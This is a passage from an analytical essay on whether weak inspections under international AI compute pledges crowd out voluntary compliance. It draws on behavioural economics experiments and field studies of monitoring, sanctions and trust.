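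If this explanation is correct, how a check is presented matters as well as how strong it is. A published schedule of penalties would be more likely to make people calculate whether complying is worthwhile than an inspection that the treaty describes as part of a shared duty. Incentives can also make people more willing to comply by reminding them of a duty.

### Loss of autonomy

The psychologist Edward Deci traced intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, to feelings of competence and self-determination. When someone else begins to reward, time or supervise an activity, it no longer expresses the person's own choice. The person may then lose interest or resist, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call control aversion. This can happen even when the person doesn't feel distrusted, since rewards can have much the same effect as close supervision.

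This explanation is the hardest of the four to apply to states. Nobody declares training runs for enjoyment, so inspections can do little harm by making the task less enjoyable. But governments do guard their sovereignty, and the officials and engineers who deal with inspectors may do the minimum if they see them as intruders.

If autonomy is what matters, the harm from a check depends on how intrusive it is, not on how much it detects. An inspector stationed in a data centre would do more harm than a satellite, even if the satellite detected more. A check that B proposed or helped to design should do less harm than an identical one that A imposed.

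### Whether the loss comes at once or grows

None of these explanations settles how much motivation a weak check destroys compared with a strong one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes write a person's moral motive to contribute to a public good, in words, as

moral motive = baseline × (1 + presence effect + size effect × size of the incentive)

The presence effect applies in full as soon as any incentive exists, while the size effect grows with the incentive. Either effect can be negative (crowding out) or positive (crowding in). Because both multiply the baseline, the most committed parties can lose the most. Halving a moral cost of 12 removes 6 units, while halving a moral cost of 2 removes only 1.

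In the reference case, the detection probability is the size of the incentive. Suppose the value of secrecy varies evenly across B's runs from 0 to 40, B loses 40 if A finds a hidden run, and the moral cost to B of breaking its word is 12 when there are no checks. B declares a run when the expected gain from hiding it is at most the moral cost. The table gives the share of runs B declares in three cases.

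| Detection probability | Moral cost stays at 12 | Moral cost drops to 6 with any check | Moral cost falls by 0.6 per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 37% | 21% | 29% |
| 15% | 53% | 35% | 26% |
| 30% | 86% | 64% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the mere presence of a check reduces the motivation to comply voluntarily, the weakest checks produce less compliance than no checks. Above a detection probability of about 12%, fear of detection outweighs the lost motivation, and strong checks produce more compliance than weak checks or none. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's linear model, only a loss caused by the check's presence produces this pattern. If the loss instead grows with the size of the incentive, it either weakens the incentive or, if it grows steeply enough, makes every increase in the incentive counterproductive.

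The last column eventually recovers because the example does not let B's moral cost fall below zero. Once the detection probability reaches 20%, B has no moral motive left to lose, so stronger checks deter B more, as in Becker's model. A steep size effect can therefore also make moderate checks worse than none, but it makes very weak checks almost harmless.

This difference affects how A should introduce inspections. With a presence effect, starting small is the worst choice, and A should either leave B unchecked or go well past 12%. With a steep size effect, a small pilot looks safe because B declares 29% of its runs instead of 30%, but that result would mislead A about the effect of tripling inspections.

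A check can also crowd out motivation and still appear to work. At 15% detection with a presence effect, B declares 35% of its runs, up from 30% without checks, but it would have declared 53% if its motivation had stayed intact. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call it a common mistake to conclude from a positive effect that no crowding out occurred.

Distrust and calculation seem to depend more on whether checking happens at all, because the decision to check is what reveals a low opinion of the other party or leads it to treat compliance as a calculation. The effect of a check on beliefs about others' compliance depends more on how strict the check is, and in van der Weele's model a mild sanction is even good news. Loss of autonomy probably grows with the intrusiveness of the check, and a weak inspection regime could be as intrusive as a strong one.

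### Reassurance

Checks can also raise voluntary compliance, by making each side more confident in the other. Suppose that A and B each choose between restraint and racing, with these payoffs to A (B's are the mirror image):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Here, unlike in the reference case, a state does worse by cheating on an honest partner, since racing alone brings 3 and mutual restraint brings 4. A therefore has a reason to race only if it fears that B will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If q is the chance that B restrains, restraint brings A 4q on average and racing brings 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so restraint is better only if q is above two-thirds. Whether a pledge resembles this game depends on the governments. Van der Weele shows that the same collective problem can be a matter of trust for conditional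 cooperators and a constant temptation to cheat for egoists.

Suppose each state thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will show restraint. Both race and get 2, although both would have preferred mutual restraint and a payoff of 4. A modest check could raise their estimates enough to change this by deterring some cheating. If A believes inspections would stop B in one of every five cases where B would otherwise have raced, A's estimate rises from 60% to 68%, just above the threshold for restraint.

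An inspection that finds nothing can have the same effect. Take two independent methods that each detect a violation 15% of the time, or about 28% together, and that never raise a false alarm. If B is restraining, the result is always clean. If B is racing, it is clean 72% of the time. After a clean result, A's estimate is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.72) = 68%

One method alone would bring it only to 64%, and A would still race. The combined check misses almost three-quarters of violations, but it still changes A's decision because A was already close to trusting B.

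Being close to the threshold also makes weak checks dangerous. Suppose A's estimate starts at 70% and A restrains itself without any monitoring. If B's sudden demand for inspections makes A suspect that B is preparing to race, and A's estimate falls to 65%, A races too. A state that starts at 90% would not change its behaviour after a shift of this size in either direction. Small checks should therefore matter most, whether they help or harm, between parties whose trust is near the threshold.

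Checking may also reassure A without building lasting trust. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a model in which incentives make good behaviour a less convincing sign of good motives, because observers can attribute it to the incentive. A learns something about B's intentions when B declares a run without monitoring, but if B is under inspection, A can't tell whether B acted out of conscience or fear of being caught. A then has less reason to expect B to keep declaring runs if the inspections stop.

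### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different responses to changes in who imposes a check, whether it binds both sides, and whether it continues.

| Explanation | A neutral body imposes the check | A accepts the same check | The check ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of distrust | Little or no harm | Less harm | Harm may last |
| News about others | Harm if the body knows members' records | Harm continues | Harm lasts |
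| Calculation | Harm continues | Harm continues | Harm fades |
| Loss of autonomy | Less harm if B consented | Harm continues | Harm fades |
| Reassurance | Benefit continues | Greater benefit | Benefit fades unless trust has grown |

A monitored party can infer distrust or bad news from an inspection only if whoever ordered it had a choice and relevant information. If a lottery assigned inspections and compliance still fell, calculation or resentment would be the likelier cause. In *Sanctions that signal*, Galbiati, Schlag and Van Der Weele tested this contrast by comparing sanctions that the experimenter introduced with sanctions that a well-informed participant chose.

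If A opens its own data centres to inspection on the same terms, B has less reason to feel singled out. B also gains evidence about whether A is complying, which it needs because in the assurance game each side restrains itself only if it trusts the other to do the same. But mutual inspections don't prevent either government from treating the pledge as a calculation of gains and risks rather than an obligation.

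Behaviour after a check ends is harder to interpret. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat a fall in cooperation that outlasts an incentive as a hint that the incentive has changed what people value, though they accept that other explanations are possible. For example, van der Weele points out that a government can't take back information, so trust may not return when sanctions end. Bénabou and Tirole likewise predict that incentives can have a weak positive effect while they last and a negative one after the principal withdraws them. A lasting fall would therefore count against explanations based on calculation or loss of autonomy, but it could still come from bad news or changed values. Asking the parties what they expect of one another would help to separate these two explanations, since bad news lowers those expectations, whereas a change in a party's own values need not.

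## Laboratory experiments on control, weak sanctions and review

Sliwka disputed the interpretation of the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with weaker results. A separate group of experiments more closely resembles an agreement that inspectors can only partly check.

### A minimum chosen by a partner

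Falk and Kosfeld paired people anonymously as a principal and an agent. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The principal received two points for each one the agent transferred. The principal could either let the agent transfer any amount or impose a minimum, which was 5 points for some pairs, 10 for others and 20 for the rest. Each agent stated in advance how much they would transfer in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's transfers with and without a minimum.

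The agents did not behave as if they were purely self-interested. If they had, they would have transferred nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so control could only have helped the principal.

| Minimum | Average transfer if free | Average transfer if controlled | Net effect of control | Possible size of the hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −12.9 | 12.9 to 17.9 |
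| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 | 5.5 to 15.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | −1.3 | 1.3 to 21.3 |

The last column follows from splitting each agent's response into a direct and an indirect part. Take an agent who would transfer 40 points if free, and who transfers 15 when the principal imposes a minimum of 10. The minimum has no direct effect on her, because she was already above it. The whole drop of 25 points is indirect, and this is the hidden cost of control. Another agent would transfer 4 points if free and transfers 10 under the same minimum. The direct effect on him is a gain of 6, and any resentment he feels can't reduce his transfer, because the rules stop him from going lower. Averaged over the two agents, control raises transfers by 3 points directly and lowers them by 12.5 indirectly, a net loss of 9.5.

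The published averages give only the net effect. But a minimum can't raise anyone's transfer by more than its own size, so the average hidden cost must lie between the net loss and the net loss plus the minimum.

Principals lost the most from the weakest control. Those who imposed a minimum of 5 earned about 24 points on average, compared with about 50 for those who left the agent free. A hidden cost of 15 points at all three minimums would fit the figures, so they don't show that a low minimum offends people more than a high one. The net result would still improve as the minimum rose, because a higher minimum makes the least generous agents give more. This would be Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's presence effect, in which any control causes the full loss and only the benefit grows as control gets stronger.

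Falk and Kosfeld asked the agents how they perceived control, and most of those who had reacted badly described it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy. Another version of the game helps to separate the two. When the rules of the experiment set a minimum of 10, agents transferred 28.7 points on average, compared with 17.5 when the principal imposed the same minimum. Both versions limited the agents' freedom equally, but a partner chose to impose the limit in only one of them. This favours the explanations based on distrust and on news about other people, and it counts against the idea that any limit on people's choices makes them less generous.

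Agents under the rule-based minimum even gave more than free agents had (28.7 against 23.0), perhaps because they read the rule as a hint about what was expected of them. Similarly, Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2014), in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, found that minimum contributions acted as a norm and sometimes raised giving in groups whose members had unequal amounts to give.

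Galbiati, Schlag and Van Der Weele also found that the source of a sanction matters. In their game, everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort anyone made. When a well-informed participant chose the sanction, cooperative players took it as a sign that others were likely to make less effort, which cancelled the sanction's incentive effect on them. By the same reasoning, an inspection that a treaty assigns by a fixed rule should damage goodwill less than one that a rival government requests.

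### Four repetitions of the control game

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 in four separate samples, with 476 participants in total. Hidden costs appeared in three of the four repetitions, so some agents do give less when a principal controls them. But the hidden costs significantly outweighed the benefits of control in only one of the eight treatments.

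These results support a narrower claim than the original experiment did. Control by a partner often destroys some goodwill, but usually not enough to leave the partner clearly worse off. The seven other treatments don't prove that control is harmless, because each had about 30 agents (if each participant took part in one treatment and half were agents), and a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed in a group that small.

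When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead asked for hypothetical choices, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People apparently expect to resent control more than they do when their own earnings depend on the decision. This is a reason for caution about any evidence that relies on imagined reactions, including officials' predictions that inspections would damage a relationship.

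### Weak sanctions that a party can evade

Unlike an agent in Falk and Kosfeld's game, who can't break the minimum, a party to a compute pledge can break its promise and hope that nobody notices. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, put participants in a position more like this one, as managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to run equipment that cleans their emissions. The equipment cost money to run, so each firm would gain by cheating while the others kept to the agreement. In both of the studies that compared a weak sanction for cheating with no sanction, managers cooperated less under the weak sanction.

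The second study suggested a reason. Without a sanction, managers tended to see the choice as an ethical one, but with a sanction they were more likely to see it as a business decision about whether cheating would be profitable. A weak sanction is the worst case for this shift from obligation to calculation, because it leaves cheating profitable. However, the managers were playing a role in an invented industry, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' result for hypothetical choices suggests that such scenarios can exaggerate the damage.

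Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, studied this kind of problem in rural Colombia and paid people for their decisions. The 112 participants lived in areas that depend on local forests, and most had known one another for years. In each round, villagers in groups of eight privately chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood. Gathering earned money for the gatherer but damaged the water supply for everyone. The group earned most if each villager chose one month. If everyone considered only their own earnings, each would choose six months and earn about 24% as much.

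After eight to eleven rounds without rules, the researchers limited villagers in five of the groups to one month of gathering. In every round there was a 50% chance that a monitor would check one of the eight villagers, so each villager faced a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%). Checks were always accurate, and a checked villager lost 100 points for each month over the limit. The expected fine for an extra month was therefore 6.25 points. Under the game's payoff formula, a villager whose neighbours all respected the limit gained about 43 points from the first extra month. Deterring that villager would have required a 43% chance of a check, about seven times the actual chance.

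If the villagers had been purely self-interested, even this weak enforcement would have cut their gathering from six months to five and raised their expected earnings by 73%. Without any rule, however, they had gathered for only 4.3 months on average.

| | Before the rule | First three rounds under the rule | Last three rounds under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average months of gathering | 4.32 (eight rounds) | 2.60 | 4.13 |
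| Average earnings per round, in pesos | 403 (last three rounds) | 537 | 366 |
| Average months below the self-interested choice | 3.53 (last three rounds) | 4.96 | 1.66 |

At first the villagers largely obeyed, and after three rounds the rule would have looked like a success. Then they learned how rarely anyone paid a fine, and they could see from the group total, which the monitors announced each round, that others were exceeding the limit. By the last rounds they gathered about as much wood as before the rule and earned less.

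Cardenas and colleagues measured concern for the group as the gap between what a villager chose and what would have earned that villager the most, given everyone else's choices. This gap fell by more than half, and they conclude that the rule crowded out concern for others. But the gap narrowed partly because the fines lowered the self-interested choice, while the villagers' actual gathering stayed about the same. The fines themselves probably account for about 20 of the 37 pesos of lost earnings, since an average excess of three months carried an expected fine of about 20 points, worth one peso each.

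The sample is also small, with only five groups. One group showed more restraint under the rule than before and earned 641 pesos a round at the end. The other four earned 296, down from 373, and behaved almost exactly as self-interested players would. The experiment shows fairly firmly that the fine, which should have reduced gathering, produced no lasting reduction. Fear of the fine replaced a similar amount of voluntary restraint.

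Letting groups talk worked better than imposing the rule. The other nine groups had no rule or fines but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average gathering fell from 4.39 to 3.53 months, their earnings rose from 370 to 471 pesos, and the improvement lasted until the end.

A weak sanction can also move cheating to a place that nobody checks. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, found that when people had more than one way to defect, a sanction could leave the group worse off, especially when people did not expect the other members to cooperate. In the reference case, A might inspect declared training runs closely but have little chance of finding a hidden site. If B distrusts A, it may stop understating its declared runs and move them to the hidden site, where A knows even less about them.

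### Low, medium and high enforcement

Weak enforcement can produce better compliance than medium enforcement. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, studied contracts in which one party must commit before knowing whether the other will perform. If the other party breaks the contract, a court may or may not enforce it. Their model predicts that people perform when the chance of enforcement is low or high, but not when it is medium. It also predicts that people become more trustworthy over time under low enforcement and less trustworthy under medium enforcement, and their laboratory results supported this prediction.

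Some invented numbers show how this could happen. A buyer gains 5 if a seller delivers and loses 10 if the seller doesn't and the court fails to act, so the buyer should sign only if the chance of getting the goods, with or without the court's help, is above two-thirds. Half of all sellers are honest. A dishonest seller gains 10 by keeping the money and loses 10 if the court steps in, so only a chance of enforcement of at least 50% will deter him.

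If the court enforces 20% of broken contracts, a buyer who signs with a random seller has a 60% chance of getting the goods, which is too low to justify the risk. Buyers deal only with sellers they have reason to trust, so sellers benefit from a reputation for honesty. If the court enforces 40%, the chance is 70% and buyers sign with anyone. Dishonest sellers now get contracts and break them, and honest sellers gain nothing from their honesty. If the court enforces 60%, every seller delivers. The medium level is harmful because buyers stop being selective while enforcement is still too weak to make every seller deliver.

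The managers in Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment behaved worse under weak enforcement, but they could not choose whom to deal with. Buyers in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment had that choice, which gave trustworthy people an advantage. A pledge between two rival powers, A and B, falls between these cases, because A can't replace B with a more honest superpower but can decide how far to rely on B's promise. If A knows that its inspections catch very little, it will probably keep looking for other evidence of B's honesty, and B will have a reason to supply it. If moderately good inspections lead A to stop looking, B has less to gain by being open.

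In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (2025), Bartling, Fehr and colleagues varied both trust and the strength of enforcement and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. Their explanation is that better enforcement can make a good outcome possible, but other outcomes may also be stable, and the parties reach the good one only if they expect each other to be trustworthy. Better inspections may therefore achieve less between two governments that think the worst of each other than between governments that already have some confidence in each other.

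### Penalties imposed or chosen by vote

Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, compared mild and severe penalties and varied who introduced them. Players in groups of three strangers each received 20 points, which they could keep or put into a common fund. The fund paid every member half a point for each point contributed, so the group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did better by keeping the points. Keeping all 20 points instead of contributing them gained a player 10. A mild penalty of 4 points for contributing less than the full amount reduced that gain to 6, while a severe penalty of 14 points made holding back unprofitable.

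The researchers imposed the penalty on 42 of the 102 students. The other 60 voted on it within their groups, where two votes out of three passed it. Every student played each version once and learned the results only at the end.

| Penalty | Average contribution, imposed | Average contribution, accepted by vote | Average contribution, rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | | |
| Mild (4 points) | 38% | 64% | 22% |
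| Severe (14 points) | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The severe penalty worked whether the experimenters imposed it or the group voted for it. When the experimenters imposed the mild penalty, contributions rose only from 30% to 38%, which could have been chance. When a group accepted the same penalty by vote, contributions reached 64%. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), reports the same pattern.

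The result of the vote changed the contributions of both students who had voted for the penalty and those who had voted against it. Tyran and Feld could check whether cooperative people had voted for the penalty and would have contributed anyway, because each student stated a contribution for every possible result of the vote. Students who had voted yes contributed 62% if the penalty passed and 17% if it failed, while those who had voted no contributed 68% and 23%.

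Votes seem to have worked by changing what people expected of each other. Students expected the other two to contribute about 25% if neither voted for the penalty, and about 95% if both did. These expectations were nearly the same for the mild penalty as for the severe one, although a mild penalty gives a selfish player no reason to contribute. Students who expected more from others also gave more themselves, which is called conditional cooperation. The mild penalty strengthened this cooperation because voting for it signaled good intentions.

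Imposing mild penalties did no measurable harm in this experiment, which is some evidence against a general rule that weak sanctions backfire. But every violation by the students in St. Gallen brought the penalty, and a small certain fine may feel different from a larger one that hardly anyone pays. The villagers in Colombia could watch the rule fail round after round, whereas the students never saw a violation go unpunished.

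Other work also finds that it matters who adopts a rule. The review *Trust and the Law* (2022) concludes that laws imposed by an experimenter, or by one participant with the power to decide alone, tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while laws adopted by referendum tend to raise cooperation. States normally have to consent to a treaty's inspections, so a compute pledge seems more like a law adopted by referendum. It is less like one if a side signs under threat of sanctions or export controls, because its signature is then weak evidence of its intentions. Rejecting a rule may also reduce cooperation. After a failed vote on the mild penalty, contributions were 22%, compared with 30% among students who never had the chance to vote, though a difference of that size could be chance. If A proposes inspections and B refuses, both may expect less of each other than if nobody had raised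 the subject.

Formal penalties can also replace informal ones. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) describes a game in which groups of four could punish members who contributed little, with or without an additional mild legal sanction. The legal sanction partly replaced the punishment that players gave one another, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less. A compute pledge without a penalty clause depends on informal punishment, such as protest and bad publicity, and a state that would have protested might leave the matter to an inspectorate if there were one.

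### After the sanction ends

The parties might run early inspections as a pilot and later drop them. If checks only added fear of detection, compliance would return to its old level when they stopped. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, tested this in three experiments using a method they called "Removing The Sanction". Some participants played first with a sanction on defection and then without it, while others never had one. The researchers asked all participants how much they trusted their fellow group members.

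Participants who had experienced the sanction trusted the others less and doubted that they cooperated from inner motivation. The sanction also lowered cooperation where trust had been high at the start. This matches Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's point that an incentive makes good behaviour less informative about people's motives. Mulder and colleagues measured beliefs about others directly, so the result also suggests that the sanction did harm partly by changing those beliefs.

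*Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Chen, Pillutla and Yao, 2009) reports two similar experiments that used rewards as well as punishments. Cooperation fell significantly after the researchers removed either, and lower trust in others' cooperation helped explain the drop. A moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the sanctions did, and its effect was more likely to last.

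People may also come to depend on a sanction. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system in a social dilemma* (2005), Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues found that participants who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly, whatever they heard about how the group was doing. Having the system also made them more pessimistic about reaching a good result together. The researchers suggest that introducing a sanctioning system can have irreversible consequences.

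These results are a reason to avoid a short trial of inspections. If A and B inspect each other for a year and then stop, each may trust the other less than it did at the start, even if neither cheated. This concern is weaker where trust is already low, as it may be between rival powers, because the harm to cooperation appeared among people who had trusted each other. The experiments give no reason to avoid a permanent inspectorate.

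### Pledges with review but no penalty

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, modelled the Paris climate agreement, in which countries set their own targets and others assess them. Players chose a target for their group, announced individual pledges and then decided how much to contribute to a common good. Some groups had a review process, in which players could express approval or disapproval of one another's behaviour. Players were not fined for breaking a pledge.

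Review was more likely to affect the group's target and the pledges than the contributions. Even where it raised average contributions, the effect was fairly small. Review didn't undermine cooperation here, but it was a weak substitute for enforcement.

Such a result can make compliance look worse while behaviour improves. Suppose a player pledges 60 and contributes 50 without review, but pledges 75 and contributes 52 with it. The shortfall grows from 10 to 23 even though the contribution rises. If a compute agreement invited states to announce their own limits and then published how well they kept them, a larger gap between the limits and actual use might mean only that the limits had become more ambitious. The amount of compute each state used would be a better measure.

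Barrett and Dannenberg's design is closer to the AI pledges of 2026 than any of the games with fines, because it has public promises, outside opinions and no penalty. But its players could see what everyone had contributed, whereas a state reviewing a rival's compute pledge has incomplete evidence. If complete information had only a small effect on contributions, incomplete information would probably have a smaller one.

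### Limits of the experiments

A minimum transfer guarantees the principal something and the agent can't cheat on it, whereas an inspection only changes the odds of getting caught. The part of Falk and Kosfeld's result that could carry over is the reaction above the minimum, in the conduct that control doesn't reach. For state B, this would include runs at sites that inspectors can't enter and courtesies that the pledge never required, such as answering informal questions about a run slightly below the size limit. A check could improve compliance where inspectors look and make B less forthcoming everywhere else, and compliance statistics would record only the improvement.

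Most of these games also last a single round between strangers. Tyran and Feld chose this design to isolate moral motives, since a player who will never meet the others again can't be cooperating to protect a reputation. But governments in a compute pledge meet repeatedly. Some of their voluntary compliance rests on the value of the relationship, which inspections needn't damage, so inspections could reduce that compliance by a smaller share than in the laboratory. Repeated contact could also let resentment build up, which a single round can't show.

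Falk and Kosfeld's principals never face control themselves, whereas inspections between states can bind both sides. But equal treatment alone does not determine the outcome. The same rule bound everyone in the Colombia and St. Gallen experiments, yet the villagers' restraint disappeared while the students' contributions held steady under an imposed mild penalty.

The participants were mostly students who decided alone for modest sums. Tyran and Feld's participants earned about $16 in 80 minutes. The Colombian villagers had more at stake, with an average payment of 7,884 pesos, slightly above a day's minimum wage, and they had experience of the problem the game described. No experiment reproduces the stakes of a government deciding whether to hide a training run. Officials also decide in groups, with legal advice and superiors to satisfy. They may feel a slight less personally than a student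 does, or they may be quicker to see one, because looking for signs of hostility is part of their job.

The published effects may also be exaggerated. The nearest large meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, covers payment for performance, not monitoring. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) pooled 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report striking results and leave out dull ones. After the correction, the average effect of incentives shrank to zero or close to it in field experiments. In laboratory experiments it stayed positive but tiny, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

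An average near zero could mean that direct gains and hidden costs roughly cancelled out, or that incentives mostly did nothing. The correction removed an exaggeration in favour of incentives, which arose because economists had expected them to work. Researchers who set out to find hidden costs could exaggerate in the other direction. Cala and colleagues also cite a survey of 82 related papers in which the median experiment had only 15 people per condition. With so few people, only a large effect passes a significance test, and the effects that pass are often overestimates. The original drop from 25.1 to 12.2 points, which made control look so harmful, and the smaller losses in the repetitions fit that pattern.

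## Field evidence from workplaces, public rules and industry self-regulation

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, control by a partner reduced goodwill, but only small sums were at stake. Employees, parents and chemical companies have more to lose, and researchers have studied how each of them responds to checks and penalties. The chemical companies most resemble the parties to a compute pledge, because they make public promises alongside their competitors and outsiders see only part of what they do.

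### Checks at work

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment at a company that raised donations by telephone. Employees earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they could raise their pay by recording pledges from people who had refused. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to catch this. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported to the call centres. This changed the apparent rate of checks, while the researchers could still see how much cheating took place.

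When checks seemed to become rarer, a significant fraction of the employees cheated more, as Becker's model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. Employees who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of the apparent drop in checks. A single deterrence threshold for the whole workforce would therefore have been wrong, since many people were honest for reasons unrelated to the checks.

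This result is evidence against the idea that lighter monitoring makes people behave better, but crowding out could still have occurred. The company was already checking pledges before the experiment began. If the mere presence of checks destroys some goodwill, that goodwill was already lost, and changing the rate of checks would not restore it.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) followed 392 restaurants in five companies as the restaurants adopted software that detects theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mostly because existing employees changed their behaviour and not because dishonest ones left. Waiters who could no longer steal may have put more effort into selling. However, the software could trace a theft to a particular waiter, so this monitoring was stronger than an early compute agreement would have.

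Monitoring can also affect work that nobody checks. Belot and Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins and checked the accuracy of some of their work. Checks improved accuracy only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. Punctuality, which the researchers did not monitor or reward, became substantially worse whether the penalties were harsh or mild. Theft of coins did not change, and about 10% of the students stole some. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted.

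Mild penalties had the worst results, because they did not improve accuracy and still reduced punctuality. This matches the presence effect in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model and supports the worry that inspections would make B less forthcoming about matters that inspectors don't check.

*Adverse Effects of Control* (Herz and Zihlmann, 2024) reports a field experiment in which control lowered performance on challenging tasks but not on simple ones. Filling in a declaration is fairly simple, and an inspector can compare it with a fixed form. Helping an inspector understand an unusual training run is harder, and an engineer who resents the inspector can do it badly without breaking any rule.

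### A fine for late parents

The best-known field study of crowding out tested a penalty for behaviour that was already visible. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay. After four weeks, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, and the other four made no change.

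Late arrivals rose to roughly twice their previous level at the six centres with the fine, with no such increase at the other four. The fine was small, about what a babysitter charged for 30 to 40 minutes. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now see the extra time as a service they were paying for.

A fine can increase the behaviour it penalises if it reduces guilt. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that arriving late is worth 17 shekels to a parent, but the guilt is as unpleasant to her as losing 20, so she arrives on time. If a 10-shekel fine reduces her guilt to the equivalent of losing 5, the fine and guilt together are as unpleasant as losing 15, and she arrives late.

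The centres withdrew the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and lateness stayed at about its new, higher level for the remaining four weeks. If guilt had recovered fully, lateness should have returned to its original level. If guilt had stayed at 5 in the example, removing the fine should have made lateness even more attractive, because the total deterrent would have dropped from 15 to 5. The steady rate suggests either that a little guilt returned or that the fine had deterred hardly anyone. Habit could also explain it, and four weeks is too short to tell whether the change was permanent.

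Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contracts did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents could only guess how the centre would react if they were often late. They learned from the small fine that the reaction would be mild, and they still knew this after the centre withdrew the fine.

The same thing could happen in the reference case, where the pledge sets no automatic penalty. The deterrence threshold of 20% depends on B's expected loss of 40, which comes mainly from the risk that A will leave the agreement. Suppose the two states agree on a formal penalty worth 5, and B concludes that A will impose it rather than leave. The threshold rises to 10/15, or about 67%. B has a stronger reason to cheat even if its sense of duty has not changed. A treaty could avoid this by stating that a formal penalty does not replace the right to withdraw.

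The study has limits as evidence about partial monitoring. Teachers could see every late arrival, but the centres lacked a strong penalty. The study also covered only ten centres, all in one city. Still, parents were making real decisions that affected their daily lives, and they responded in the opposite way to what a simple deterrence model predicts.

### Voluntary and enforced COVID-19 measures

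During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments faced a similar choice between recommending protective measures and enforcing them. Schmelz (2021), in *Enforcement May Crowd Out Voluntary Support for COVID-19 Policies*, surveyed 4,799 people in Germany near the end of the first lockdown, in spring 2020. Respondents reported how far they would support measures such as masks, vaccination and a contact-tracing app if the measures were voluntary and if the government enforced them.

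A substantial share of respondents showed control aversion, meaning they supported the measures more when they were voluntary. This was rare for masks but common for vaccination and the tracing app. The difference is consistent with the loss-of-autonomy explanation, since an injection and an app that records people's contacts are more intrusive than a mask.

Control aversion was less common among people who trusted the government and the information it provided, and among people who grew up under East Germany's coercive government. Past experience of control may therefore affect how a person interprets a new check, and governments with different histories of inspection could react differently to the same terms.

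Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 Vaccination Resistance*, surveyed people in Germany during the first and second waves of the pandemic. Opposition to compulsory vaccination grew between the two waves, while support for voluntary vaccination was higher than for compulsory vaccination and did not decline. Public distrust was associated with doubts about the vaccine's effectiveness and a belief that compulsion would restrict freedom. They also modelled vaccination as a process in which people copy one another. In their model, someone who sees neighbours choose vaccination learns that they consider it worthwhile, but learns much less if the law requires it.

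These surveys measured what people said about partly hypothetical policies, since no COVID-19 vaccine was available when Schmelz asked about one. Hypothetical choices exaggerated the harm from control in Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' experiments.

By contrast, *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake* (Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that vaccinations increased after governments announced that people would need proof of vaccination to enter restaurants and other public places. Weekly first doses in Canadian provinces rose by more than 60%. The paper estimated that similar rules had raised Germany's vaccination rate by about 5 percentage points by the end of October 2021.

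Both kinds of evidence can be correct. Excluding unvaccinated people from restaurants is a strong incentive and guards see most violations, so the rule could outweigh considerable resentment. Vaccination also takes only a few visits, whereas a compute pledge needs years of cooperation. Uptake figures can't show whether people became less willing to follow the next recommendation.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

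Under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, companies made a promise that no outsider checked. Public opinion of the industry had worsened during the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a set of principles and more than 100 management practices, and made them a condition of membership.

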